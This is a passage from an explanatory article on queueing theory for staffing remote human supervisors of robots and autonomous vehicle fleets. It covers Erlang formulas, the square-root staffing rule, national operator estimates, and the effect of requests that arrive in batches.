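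These percentages compare two formulas applied to the same measurements. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment did not show how many drones anyone could manage. The ranking of the designs is also uncertain, because only three people used each one and the effect of design on unnoticed waits was not statistically significant overall. The number of replanning events did have a clear effect on those waits. The finding that unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues is better supported, at least for a supervisor who has to watch for trouble.

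At a remote support desk, the vehicle sends a request, and software can assign it to a particular person and sound an alarm. This should prevent many of the waits that happen because the supervisor hasn't noticed a request, though perhaps not all. In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, a warning appeared beside a robot's button when it needed a new task, yet robots still waited even when the supervisor had only two to look after.

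A supervisor who has noticed the problem also needs time to recall what the machine was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this reorientation time from the rest of the interaction. If reorientation added a minute to each visit in the warehouse, the mean interaction would take 3 minutes instead of 2. The number of robots running would fall from 7.5 to 5.7, and the mean wait would rise from 4 minutes to more than 10.

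### Does adding the wait fix the formula?

Crandall and Cummings tested the new formula, NT/(IT + WT) + 1, on their teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Unlike the basic formula, it gave similar answers for every team size, but the answers were too low. Using the average times from the experiment, it puts the upper limit at between 1.6 and 1.8 robots, although the teams performed best with four to six.

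In the warehouse example, the calculated capacity changes with the size of the team measured, even though the robots and the supervisor are the same. Neglect and interaction times stay fixed at 18 and 2 minutes, and the wait comes from the queueing model. A manager who measured a team of two robots would find a wait of 0.2 minutes and calculate a capacity of 9.2. The result would be 7.6 for a team of four, 5.0 for eight, and 4.0 for ten. It changes because the wait depends on the number of robots, which is the quantity the formula is supposed to predict. The calculated capacity varied less in the maze experiment because people with more robots also left them alone for longer, so neglect time and waiting time rose together.

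The formula needs a second equation that gives the wait for each team size. Sztrik proves a result that supplies one: a machine that has just stopped finds, on average, the same queue that an outside observer would see in a team with one machine fewer. With exponential interaction times, its expected wait is IT multiplied by that number of stopped machines. This allows the waits to be worked out one team size at a time:

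1. A single robot never waits. It is out of action for 2 minutes in every 20, so the average number stopped is 0.1.
2. In a team of two, a robot that stops finds 0.1 others ahead of it on average and waits 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes. Each robot is then out of action for 2.2 minutes in every 20.2, and the average number stopped is 2 × 2.2/20.2 = 0.218.
3. In a team of three, the wait is 0.218 × 2 = 0.44 minutes, and so on.

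With six robots, the wait is 1.45 minutes, and the formula gives a maximum team size of 6.2. With seven, the wait is 1.93 minutes, and the maximum falls to 5.6. Six is therefore the largest team the formula allows when the wait is calculated for that team size.

Rearranging the equation shows that N equals NT/(IT + WT) + 1 exactly when, on average, one robot is either waiting or receiving help. That is a possible service standard, but the mathematics gives no reason to choose one stopped robot over any other number, and the supervisor of six robots is busy only 56 percent of the time. The formula counts a robot's wait as supervisor time. This is wrong for a wait in the queue, because the supervisor is then helping another robot, whose interaction time the formula already counts. It is closer to the truth for an unnoticed wait, because the supervisor is then doing nothing useful.

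The cost of an idle robot is a better guide to team size. Suppose a warehouse wants about 300 robots running. It could have 60 supervisors with six robots each, or 40 supervisors with ten each. The second plan needs 20 fewer supervisors but 40 more robots, so it is cheaper if a supervisor costs more than twice as much as a robot. The comparison also has to include any harm a stopped robot can cause. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) took a similar approach, relating a supervisor's performance to the cost of a mission. That paper proposed a single-server queue to calculate the waits and looked for a range of team sizes with enough drones to avoid missing targets, but not so many that they cost more than they add, according to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007).

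Nehme and Cummings then included lost awareness in a simulated queue. They assumed that a supervisor overlooks machines more often when very busy or bored, and that the resulting delay can reach a quarter of a machine's neglect time. Across twelve combinations of team and supervision style, performance fell sharply as the supervisor became busier. Part of that result follows from the assumption, so it does not measure how much awareness a real supervisor would lose. But the assumption implies that a stall could do damage twice, by creating a queue and then by making the supervisor slower to notice new problems. Later work also moved away from a single fixed capacity. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting overload.

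### Robots that decide whether to join the queue

A robot that can see a long queue may do better to try to solve its problem without help. Queueing theorists call this decision not to join the queue "balking". It differs from abandonment, in which a customer joins and later gives up.

Naor published the first mathematical model of balking in 1969. A customer receives a reward R for being served, and each minute of waiting costs C. With *n* customers ahead and a mean service time of IT, joining is worthwhile if R is at least *n* × C × IT. Three interactions take 6 minutes on average, so a warehouse robot that valued help as much as 6 minutes of its time would join behind up to three others and balk if there were four.

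The model leaves out the consequences of a robot balking and then failing. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) included them in a simulation of five boats that monitor water quality. A boat that carried on without help failed with probability 0.9 if its battery was low, 0.4 if it was crossing a dangerous area, and 0.2 if it was going where it might lose its connection. Fixing a failure took the supervisor longer than handling the original request would have.

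The boats learned by trial and error whether to join the queue. Joining earned a lower score the longer the queue was, while balking, or not joining, earned a small reward if the boat got through and a penalty if it failed. In 30 test runs, boats that could see the queue's length spent up to 68 percent less time idle in total than boats that always joined and received help in order of arrival. Their average wait was 40 percent shorter than that of boats that learned without seeing the queue. Requests took up about 93 percent of the supervisor's capacity, so there was a lot of waiting to avoid. The gain would probably be smaller with a less busy supervisor, and balking would be a poor choice wherever a failure does more than waste time.

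Raeissi and Farinelli also assumed that two boats would almost never need help at the same instant, so each could see the queue left by the previous one. This assumption fails after a common shock. If the ten warehouse robots stopped together but decided one at a time, four would join under the 6-minute rule and six would balk. If all ten checked the queue at the same moment, each would find it empty and join, and they would wait 9 minutes on average, the same as with no rule. For balking to work after a shock, something must therefore put the requests in order before the robots decide.

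*Respect Your Emotion* (2019) uses a software agent to manage requests for a single supervisor's help. When several robots choose to ask at once, the agent gives each a place in line or rejects its request, weighing the cost of a longer wait against the cost of going without help. The method uses regret theory, a model of how people choose when they expect to regret a bad outcome. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) extends the problem to several supervisors and robots that stay stuck after a fault until someone helps them. It treats choosing which robot to help as a "restless bandit" problem, in which every robot's condition keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. Ranking robots by a priority index that accounts for what may happen later performs better than choosing whatever looks best at the moment. The calculation assumes that the robots are independent.

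Other researchers have studied when a robot should ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used records of 134 missions to train an exploring robot to send an alert when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. With the learned policy, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than with a fixed rule, which raised an alert whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had stopped covering new ground. Fewer requests would shorten any queue, but the study paired one robot with one person, so it did not test robots that compete for the same supervisor.

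A dispatcher can also avoid a queue by holding back a robot that will soon need help when nobody is free to give it. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two delivery robots using 33,079 transport requests from a German hospital. People had to load and unload the robots and sometimes clean them. One dispatch rule forecast how much staff time each robot would need and chose the option that would make deliveries least late. Under this rule, 46 percent of robot missions began when none of the hospital's transport staff were free, compared with 18 percent when the dispatcher chose missions at random. The rule used robots mainly when people were busy, which was also when a robot was most likely to have to wait for help.

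In the machine-repair model, robots stop without regard to how busy the supervisor is. But in the hospital simulation, the dispatch rule pushed requests for help into the busiest periods, with no external shock. Siwek and Świetlicka then added a gate that let a robot start only if idle workers could load and unload it. Calls to staff fell by half and deliveries were less late, mostly because the dispatcher sent out fewer robots. Average lateness was still lowest with no robots.

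## Staffing a shared pool with Erlang's formulas

When each supervisor has their own machines, a machine can wait for its supervisor while another supervisor sits idle. A shared pool avoids this by sending each request to anyone who is free. Suppose the invented fleet of 3,000 cars had 60 supervisors, each responsible for 50 particular cars. A stopped car would wait almost six minutes on average under the machine-repair model. If the same 60 people shared all the cars, the average wait would be 1.4 seconds.

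The second figure comes from a formula that Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. It is one of three related models that all assume Poisson requests, exponential handling times and *c* equally able supervisors. They differ in what happens to a request that arrives when every supervisor is busy.

### Lost, waiting or giving up

In the Erlang B model, a request that arrives when every supervisor is busy gets no help. The model suits highway merges, because a merge is over before a busy supervisor can turn to it. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* uses Erlang B to calculate the share of risky merges that nobody supervises.

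In Erlang C, the request waits as long as necessary, as a robotaxi must when it has stopped at a closed road with no other way out. *Designing a call center with impatient customers* (2002) points out that neither model allows for callers who give up while waiting. Erlang A, where the A stands for abandonment, does this by giving each caller a limited patience that varies randomly around an average.

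A vehicle can stop waiting for a supervisor in two ways. If a car finds its own way around a delivery van, it no longer needs help. If a truck runs out of time and pulls over, somebody still has to get it moving again, so the request comes back later. The basic model treats both as permanent departures. A manager who uses it for trucks that pull over has to add the returning requests to the request rate, or the staffing estimate will be too low.

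The table applies the three models to the invented fleet, whose offered load is 50. For Erlang A, it assumes that a car waits two minutes on average before solving its own problem.

| Supervisors | Erlang B: get no help | Erlang C: wait | Erlang A: wait | Erlang A: give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5% | all, and the queue keeps growing | 52% | 5.6% |
| 55 | 5.4% | 38% | 26% | 2.1% |
| 60 | 2.2% | 12% | 9.2% | 0.6% |
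| 68 | 0.3% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 0.04% |

With 50 supervisors, the desk fails under Erlang C but works tolerably under Erlang A, with an average wait of about 7 seconds. With 68, so few cars wait that allowing them to leave the queue makes little difference.

A few callers hanging up can shorten a queue a great deal because they leave when the agents are busiest. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, give the example of 50 agents who receive 48 one-minute calls a minute. If nobody hangs up, the average wait is 20.8 seconds. If callers are willing to wait two minutes on average, 3.1 percent hang up and the average wait drops to 3.7 seconds. Removing the same 3.1 percent of calls evenly throughout the day would reduce the average wait only to 8.8 seconds.

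In Erlang A, the share of callers who give up equals the average wait divided by the average patience. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn checked this against 4,158 hourly records from an Israeli bank's call centre. The points fell close to a straight line, which implied an average patience of 446 seconds. A fleet operator could estimate its vehicles' patience in the same way, but its average wait would have to include abandoned requests. Counting only answered requests can make a desk look good by leaving out the longest waits, which ended with a truck on the hard shoulder.

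### Calculating the chance of waiting

If there were always enough supervisors, the number busy would follow a Poisson distribution with mean *a*. The Erlang B formula is the probability that exactly *c* are busy in that distribution, divided by the probability that *c* or fewer are:

B(*c*) = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*c*/*c*!)

The chance of waiting under Erlang C follows from it:

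C(*c*) = *c* × B(*c*) / (*c* − *a* + *a* × B(*c*))

Ordinary software cannot evaluate the first formula directly for a large desk, because 171! is already too big for standard floating-point arithmetic. The usual method avoids factorials by adding one supervisor at a time. It starts from B(0) = 1, since a desk with no supervisors helps nobody, and repeats

B(*c*) = *a* × B(*c* − 1) / (*c* + *a* × B(*c* − 1))

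With a load of 50, B is 0.980 with one supervisor, 0.961 with two and 0.0036 with 67. Putting the last value into the Erlang C formula gives a 1.41 percent chance of waiting. With 68 supervisors the chance is 0.99 percent, so the invented fleet needs 68 people on duty to keep the chance of waiting below 1 percent, which is a staffing buffer of 18 above the load.

Under Erlang C, the average wait among requests that have to wait is the handling time divided by the buffer. With 68 supervisors this is 2/18 of a minute, or about 7 seconds.

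Erlang B gives the same result whether handling times are exponential, constant or follow any other distribution with the same mean. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, an article on applying air traffic control principles to driverless vehicles, warn that the same is not true of arrivals. If requests do not follow a Poisson process, the formula can be wrong even when the manager has measured the average request rate and handling time perfectly.

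### The square-root rule

A simple approximation shows how staffing depends on the size of the fleet. The Poisson distribution of busy supervisors has standard deviation √*a*, and for a large desk it is close to a normal curve. The staff can therefore be written as the load plus some number *q* of standard deviations:

*c* = *a* + *q*√*a*

The simplest way to choose *q* is to treat the chance of waiting as the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by *q* standard deviations. For a 1 percent chance, *q* is 2.33. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that this underestimates the chance of waiting. A desk with only *c* supervisors clears a rush more slowly than one with unlimited staff, so it stays full for longer.

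Erlang's formulas supply the correction. Let φ(*q*) be the height of the standard normal curve at *q*, and Φ(*q*) the area to its left. Then B is approximately φ(*q*) / (Φ(*q*)√*a*). Substituting this into the formula for C makes the top and bottom of the fraction both proportional to √*a*, which cancels and leaves

C ≈ 1 / (1 + *q*Φ(*q*)/φ(*q*))

The formula no longer depends on the size of the fleet, so a given chance of waiting always corresponds to the same *q*. For a 1 percent chance, *q* is 2.37, and the rule gives 50 + 2.37 × 7.07 = 66.8, or 67 supervisors, one fewer than the exact answer.

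According to Erlang, the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used a square-root rule since 1913, but a proof came much later. Earlier theorems about busy queues either kept the number of servers fixed while utilisation approached 100 percent, so almost everyone waited, or enlarged the system at constant utilisation, so almost nobody did. *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (Halfin and Whitt, 1981) showed that if the system grows while the chance of waiting stays constant, utilisation approaches 100 percent at the rate the square-root rule implies.

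The next table shows what stricter targets cost the invented fleet.

| Chance of waiting | *q* | Supervisors by the rule | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 54 | 54 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 61 | 61 |
| 1% | 2.37 | 67 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 3.12 | 73 | 74 |
| 0.01% | 3.73 | 77 | 79 |

Making the target ten times stricter adds only five to seven people each time, because the tail of a Poisson distribution shrinks so quickly.

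A manager can also choose *q* by comparing costs. If a car's waiting costs as much per minute as a supervisor's time, the cheapest desk for the invented fleet has 56 people. If waiting costs 20 times as much, perhaps because the car is blocking a lane, the cheapest desk has 64. Both are below the 68 needed for a 1 percent chance of waiting, so the 1 percent target makes sense only if a wait is very expensive or dangerous.

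### Larger desks need proportionally fewer people

Increasing the fleet tenfold multiplies the load by ten but the buffer only by about √10, or 3.2. The exact Erlang C figures for a 1 percent chance of waiting are:

| Vehicles | Offered load | Supervisors | Buffer | Utilisation | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 42% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 68 | 18 | 74% | 44 |
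| 30,000 | 500 | 555 | 55 | 90% | 54 |

Ten companies with 3,000 vehicles each would need 680 supervisors between them. If they shared one desk, 555 would do.

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* finds the same effect with more realistic traffic. The study used road-sensor counts to reconstruct a weekday's interstate traffic in three neighbouring Californian counties. A single team for all three counties needed fewer people than a separate team for each, and the saving grew as the reliability target became stricter.

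The square-root rule explains why. If *n* equal teams merge, their combined buffer shrinks from *n* × *q*√*a* to √*n* × *q*√*a*. The saving is proportional to *q*, which is larger for a stricter target.

Hampshire and colleagues estimated staffing for 52 US metropolitan areas, assuming that a tenth of vehicles were driverless, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that help took ten minutes. To keep the chance of waiting in the peak hour to 0.1 percent, New York would need 107 remote drivers and Richmond, Virginia, would need 20. New York has about nine times as much driving as Richmond but would need only about five times as many remote drivers.

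If the target is instead an average wait of 20 seconds among the vehicles that have to wait, New York needs 108 people and Richmond 38. This average depends only on the handling time and the buffer, so every city needs 30 people beyond its load, however small the load is. A small operator may find such a target very expensive, even though hardly any of its vehicles would wait.

### Remote drivers who stay for the whole trip

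*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) analyses a ride-hailing service in which a remote driver takes control of a car, drives it to the customer, completes the trip, and can then take over any other car. The operator can therefore have more cars than drivers.

The model allows for customers who leave if there is no immediate match, as in Erlang B, and for customers who wait, as in Erlang C. In both cases, according to the University of Minnesota's *Could remote drivers be the future of ride-hailing?*, a service with more cars than drivers can serve at least as much demand as one with a driver for every car, because idle cars shorten the pick-up. If every car has a driver, a busy service may send its last free car across the city and tie up a driver for the journey. With some cars idle around the city, a free driver can usually take control of one near the customer.

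Suppose a service provides 100 trips an hour, each with a 9-minute pick-up and a 15-minute ride. The offered load is 40 drivers. If extra cars cut the pick-up to 3 minutes, the load falls to 30. Erlang's formulas cannot predict this drop because handling time is a fixed input. In the model of Benjaafar and colleagues, handling time depends on how many cars are idle and how close they are.

Even so, a remote driver serves far fewer vehicles than a supervisor who only answers questions. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch road freight and found that 0.6 remote drivers per truck were always enough to avoid all delay. That saves at least 40 percent of the drivers, but each remote driver may serve fewer than two trucks, compared with 44 cars per supervisor in the invented fleet.

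### Every vehicle in the United States

The largest pool to which anyone has applied these formulas is hypothetical. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. Travel surveys gave 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

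Nobody knew how often such vehicles would ask for help, so Goodall used disengagements as a proxy. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving stops and a human driver takes over, and companies testing in California had to report them. Waymo's 2018 rate was one per 397 hours, converted from distance to time at an average speed of 45 km/h. Goodall assumed that each request would occupy an operator for one, five or ten minutes.

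Goodall based the service target on aviation. The risk that a vehicle would need help when no operator was free had to be no higher than the risk of an airline pilot becoming incapacitated, which Goodall put at 2.32 in ten million per hour. For a vehicle that calls once in 397 hours, the target allows about one request in 11,000 to wait. Goodall calculated the staff needed for each 12-hour shift, added the two shifts together, and doubled the total to allow for days off.

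| Hours between requests | One minute each | Five minutes each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 112 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 878 | 1,658 |
| 1,000 | 1,710 | 7,772 | 15,184 |
| 397 (Waymo's rate in 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 356 (each American makes one request a year) | 4,518 | 21,214 | 41,786 |
| 185 (GM Cruise's rate in 2018) | 8,452 | 40,298 | 79,676 |
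| 44 (Waymo's rate in 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 10 | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1.44 million |
| 1 | 1.45 million | 7.19 million | 14.4 million |

The 19,072 operators are therefore the full roster. Under Erlang C, about 5,590 of them need to be on duty by day and 3,950 by night. The daytime peak load is about 5,310 erlangs, so utilisation is 95 percent.

Goodall's estimate for Uber shows how much of that efficiency comes from size. At the same request rate and five minutes per request, all of Uber's driving in 2018 would have needed 208 operators, with 52 on duty at a time. On average, only about 29 of those 52 would be busy, a utilisation of 55 percent. The calculation assumes demand is the same at every hour, so a real desk would need more people at its peak.

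The request rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Goodall notes that some disengagements were the test driver's decision, and a driverless car might request help in situations that a test driver would never have reported. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* cites press reports that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At Goodall's average speed, that is once every 5 to 11 minutes, more often than in even the bottom row of the table. Many of those interventions were probably short and routine, but disengagements do not seem to measure the same thing as requests for help.

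### Why strict targets look cheap

Goodall also found that tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ increased the number of operators by only 6.3 percent, assuming 397 hours between requests and five minutes for each. This suggests that a company running a national fleet could provide almost perfect service for little extra money.

The size of the pool is part of the explanation. With a load of 5,310, the standard deviation is 73, or 1.4 percent of the load, so even six standard deviations add little. Under the square-root rule, reducing the chance of waiting from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ increases staffing by about 5 percent. In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, the same change raises the exact number of supervisors from 68 to 99, or 46 percent.

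The standard deviation is as low as 73 only if millions of vehicles need help for unrelated reasons, as the Poisson model assumes. Goodall's daytime buffer is about 275 operators, so a nationwide rise of just over 5 percent in requests would use it up. A 10 percent rise would bring the load to about 5,840. Even a desk staffed so that only one request in a billion has to wait would have roughly 5,750 people on duty, so it would fall steadily behind. That one-in-a-billion probability covers only chance fluctuations within the model and does not account for how often a storm or a faulty software update might raise the rate by 10 percent.

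Requests that arrive in groups also make the fluctuations larger without changing the average. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that stops one car and then the cars behind it. When they allowed for highly bursty requests, their estimate for New York rose from 102 remote drivers to 122.

The Californian merging study provides some evidence that demand varies more than a steady Poisson process would. With a quarter of vehicles automated but not connected to one another, Los Angeles County needed an average of 8.1 supervisors over the day and a maximum of 32. In a Poisson distribution with a constant mean of 8.1, a count of 32 would be more than eight standard deviations above average. Rush hours, which a manager can plan for, account for some of the difference, but the study describes the peaks as potentially unpredictable and singles out an afternoon spike in Los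 Angeles.

### A million extra vehicles

Goodall also considered emergencies. Operators can schedule extra staff for a forecast snowstorm or hurricane, but not for a terrorist attack or an earthquake. Goodall's emergency scenario, based on the evacuation of lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001, adds a million automated vehicles to the road during the busiest hour of each shift.

At night, 57 percent of requests had to wait, and the average wait was 8 seconds. By day, 16 percent had to wait, and the average was under a second. The formula for these averages includes requests that were answered immediately, although Goodall describes the results as averages for vehicles in the queue. Among the requests that waited at night, the average would be about 14 seconds. Outside the busiest hours, the desk could handle the extra vehicles and still meet its target.

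These results are reassuring because the scenario adds vehicles but keeps their requests independent. Each of the million added vehicles still requests help once every 397 hours, as if the emergency had no effect on the streets. Together they add a load of 210, which is 4 percent of the daytime total and 6 percent of the night-time total. The scenario tests whether the desk can handle more traffic, but it doesn't test an event that confuses or blocks the vehicles.

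If those million vehicles instead all called at once, and each needed five minutes of help, the daytime operators would take about 15 hours to reach them all, even if they took no calls from the rest of the country.

In Goodall's later lockdown scenario, all the vehicles on Boston's roads need help at the same moment. The 19,072 operators in the comparison are the full roster, most of whom would be off duty. With about 5,590 working during the day, there would be 26 vehicles in Boston for every operator on duty nationwide.

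## Requests that arrive in groups

Erlang's formulas assume that requests reach the desk one at a time. When a fallen tree stops nine cars in a row, nine requests arrive together, and answering them all immediately takes nine free supervisors. The desk therefore needs more spare supervisors when requests arrive in groups, even when the day's request rate and offered load look ordinary.

Suppose the invented fleet sends all its requests in batches of exactly *b*, and the batches arrive independently, as a Poisson process. The desk receives 2.8 batches a minute if each contains nine requests, or about one every two minutes if each contains 49. Either way, there are 25 requests a minute and the load is still 50.

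### Measuring the bunching

Peakedness, *z*, measures how uneven the work is. It is the variance of the number of busy supervisors divided by its mean, assuming an unlimited supply of supervisors so that no request waits. When requests arrive one at a time, the number of busy supervisors is Poisson, so its variance equals its mean and *z* is 1.

Daw and Pender (2018), in *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals*, give an exact answer for batches when handling times are exponential. The result is easiest to follow if we group batches by how many of their requests are still in progress. When *j* are left, any of them may finish next, so the batch stays at that number for an average of 1/*j* of the handling time. Batches arrive at a rate of *a*/*b* per handling time, so on average *a*/(*bj*) batches have exactly *j* requests left at any moment. Daw and Pender show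 that these counts are independent Poisson variables.

Each such batch occupies *j* supervisors, which multiplies its contribution to the mean by *j* and its contribution to the variance by *j*². Adding up from *j* = 1 to *b* gives

mean = *b* × *a*/*b* = *a*

variance = (*a*/*b*) × (1 + 2 + … + *b*) = *a*(*b* + 1)/2

and so

*z* = (*b* + 1)/2

The square-root rule then needs only one change, which is to use the new standard deviation, √(*za*), in place of √*a*:

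*c* = *a* + *q*√(*za*)

The table uses *q* = 2.33, for a 1 percent target.

| Batch size | Peakedness | Standard deviation | Supervisors by the rule | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 67 | 45 |
| 9 | 5 | 15.8 | 87 | 34 |
| 49 | 25 | 35.4 | 133 | 23 |

The corrected value of 2.37 from Erlang C adds one person to each of the last two rows.

Real groups vary in size, and large ones raise *z* disproportionately. If batch sizes are random, *z* becomes half of (1 + mean of *b*² / mean of *b*). Suppose that 99 events in 100 stop a single car and the hundredth stops 49. The mean batch is only 1.48 cars, which would hardly alert a manager to a problem, but *z* is 8.9 and the rule gives 100 supervisors.

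### Borrowing from the telephone network

Peakedness comes from telephone engineering. When every line in a group was busy, the exchange sent further calls to a second group, which therefore received nothing for a while and then a run of calls whenever the first was full. *Peakedness of Traffic Carried by a Finite Trunk Group With Renewal Input* (1973), from Bell Labs, calls it well known that such traffic can suffer substantially more blocking than Poisson traffic of the same intensity. Another Bell Labs paper, *Analysis of First-Come First-Served Queuing Systems With Peaked Inputs*, extends the analysis from blocked calls to delayed ones.

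Roger Wilkinson's "equivalent random" method replaces the bunched stream with the overflow from an imaginary group of lines that receives Poisson calls. *Congestion in Blocking Systems* (1980) describes peakedness as the heart of that method. Hayward's approximation is simpler. Virtamo, in the lecture notes *Overflow traffic*, explains it as a search for "equivalent Poisson traffic" that can go into Erlang's formula. It treats every *z* requests as one large request that needs *z* servers at once:

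1. Divide the load by *z*. For batches of nine, 50/5 = 10.
2. Find the staff that Erlang's formula requires for that smaller load. With a load of 10 and a 1 percent target, Erlang C gives 18.7, interpolating between whole numbers.
3. Multiply by *z* again. The answer is 93.3, or 94 supervisors.

Hayward's method was meant for blocked calls, but the same substitution works in Erlang C. It gives seven more supervisors than the rule does, and is the better estimate.

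The batch model itself shows this. In the long run, the number of requests at the desk must rise past any level as often as it falls back. If P(*i*) is the share of time with *i* requests waiting or in progress, then

P(*i*) × min(*i*, *c*) = (*a*/*b*) × [P(*i* − 1) + P(*i* − 2) + … + P(*i* − *b*)]

where min(*i*, *c*) is the number of supervisors who are busy. Daw and colleagues derive a version of this equation that also covers random batch sizes. The "batch model" column below comes from solving it, to within about one person, for a desk that is full no more than 1 percent of the time.

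| Batch size | Rule with peakedness | Time full with that staff | Hayward | Batch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 1.4% | 68 | 68 |
| 9 | 87 | 2% | 94 | 93 |
| 49 | 133 | 3% | 162 | 159 |
| 500 | 311 | 8% | about 560 | 501 |

The rule falls short because a normal curve is symmetrical, while the workload rises suddenly when a batch arrives and then falls gradually. Erlang's formula keeps some of this asymmetry, which is why Hayward's approximation works well for batches of 9 and 49.

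### When batches are large and rare

With batches of 500, one batch arrives every 20 minutes on average, and the desk has no work about half the time. The mean number of busy supervisors is still 50 and the standard deviation is 112, but a normal curve with those values does not resemble this pattern, since a third of its area would fall below zero.

Even if all 311 supervisors recommended by the rule are free when a batch arrives, at least 189 vehicles have to wait. It would take 501 supervisors to keep the time when all of them are busy down to 1 percent, and each would be busy 10 percent of the time on average.

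A normal approximation relies on many separate contributions, each small relative to the total. Here the contributions are the batches in progress at the same time, and their number is roughly the load divided by the batch size. That number is 5.6 for batches of nine, 1.0 for batches of 49 and 0.1 for batches of 500, so the approximation gets worse down the table even though the load stays the same.

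Hayward's method errs in the opposite direction here. It converts the load of 50 into a load of 0.2. At that load, Erlang's formula gives one result for two supervisors and another for three, and the answer in between depends on the method of interpolation. Telephone engineers had run into the same difficulty, and *The Limit of the Blocking as Offered Load Decreases With Fixed Peakedness* is devoted to it.

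### Waiting behind one's own group

When requests arrive one at a time as a Poisson process, the chance that a request has to wait equals the share of time that all supervisors are busy. The two differ when requests arrive in batches, because requests in the same batch compete for the same free supervisors. If nine cars call at once when five supervisors are free, four cars have to wait, even though not all supervisors were busy when they called.

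Daw and colleagues therefore define two targets. Under the weaker one, the desk is rarely full, so that at least part of an arriving batch usually gets help immediately. The stricter one requires enough free supervisors for the entire batch. For the invented fleet, the batch model gives:

| Batch size | Desk full at most 1% of the time | 99% of batches get help in full at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
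| 9 | 93 | about 100 |
| 49 | 159 | 203 |
| 500 | 501 | about 990 |

In most rows, the two columns differ by a little less than one batch, because the desk needs enough supervisors to take a new batch on top of the requests already in progress. The last figure is so high because about one batch in a hundred arrives when roughly 490 supervisors are still busy with earlier batches.

A third measure, the share of requests that wait, may interest passengers more. With batches of 49 and the 159 supervisors that meet the weaker target, the desk is full 1 percent of the time, but about 3 percent of requests wait, and somebody waits in about one batch in fifteen. A company that checked its desk at random moments would find it full 1 percent of the time and could wrongly conclude that 99 percent of requests got help at once.

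The right target depends on what the vehicles are doing. Nine robotaxis parked behind a closed road can wait for help one at a time, but if nine cars are about to merge and each needs an answer within seconds, the fleet has to meet the stricter target to keep them all safe.

### A batch of tasks from a single car

Daw and colleagues built the most developed staffing theory for remote support when requests arrive in batches. In their model, one car sends out many simulated versions of the next few moments, and the resulting tasks form a batch. Some tasks go to several people so that their answers can be checked against one another. The batches are large by design, because examining more possible futures makes the car safer.

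The batch model gives 93 supervisors for the invented fleet, and two simpler calculations give wrong answers. Multiplying the batch rate by the batch size and treating the tasks as single requests gives 68, which is too low because it leaves out the bunching. The other method calculates the staff for one request per batch and multiplies by the batch size. With batches of nine, one request per batch is a load of 5.6, which needs 13 supervisors, or 117 after multiplying. That is too high because it leaves out the savings from letting any supervisor take any task.

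Daw and colleagues instead study what happens as the batch size *n* becomes very large. They give the desk *cn* operators and measure the queue in batches rather than tasks. Here, *c* is the number of operators per unit of batch size.

As batches get bigger, the randomness of individual handling times averages out. If 500 tasks have exponential handling times with a mean of two minutes, close to half will be finished after 1.4 minutes every time. The randomness of the batches' arrival times does not average out, because making batches bigger does not make them more frequent. The queue comes to behave like a storage process, a mathematical description of a reservoir whose level jumps when a storm arrives and then falls in a fixed way until the next one.

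While unfinished requests outnumber supervisors, every supervisor is busy and the backlog shrinks at a constant rate. Once there are fewer requests than supervisors, some supervisors are idle, and the backlog shrinks at a rate proportional to the number of requests left. If 500 requests arrive at once when all 311 supervisors are idle, the number of unfinished requests falls by about 156 a minute until it reaches 311, and then halves every 1.4 minutes.

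The advantage of the storage process is that mathematicians already had equations for the long-run share of time it spends above a given level. For fixed batches at least as large as the desk, the equations simplify. In the notation used for the invented fleet, where *c* is again the number of supervisors, the share of time the desk is full is approximately

*a*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / (*bc*)

For a load of 50 and batches of 500, this formula gives 7.7 percent with 311 supervisors and exactly 1 percent with 500. Larger desks have no such short formula, so Daw and colleagues compute the answer numerically.

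### Taxi fleets and ten cities

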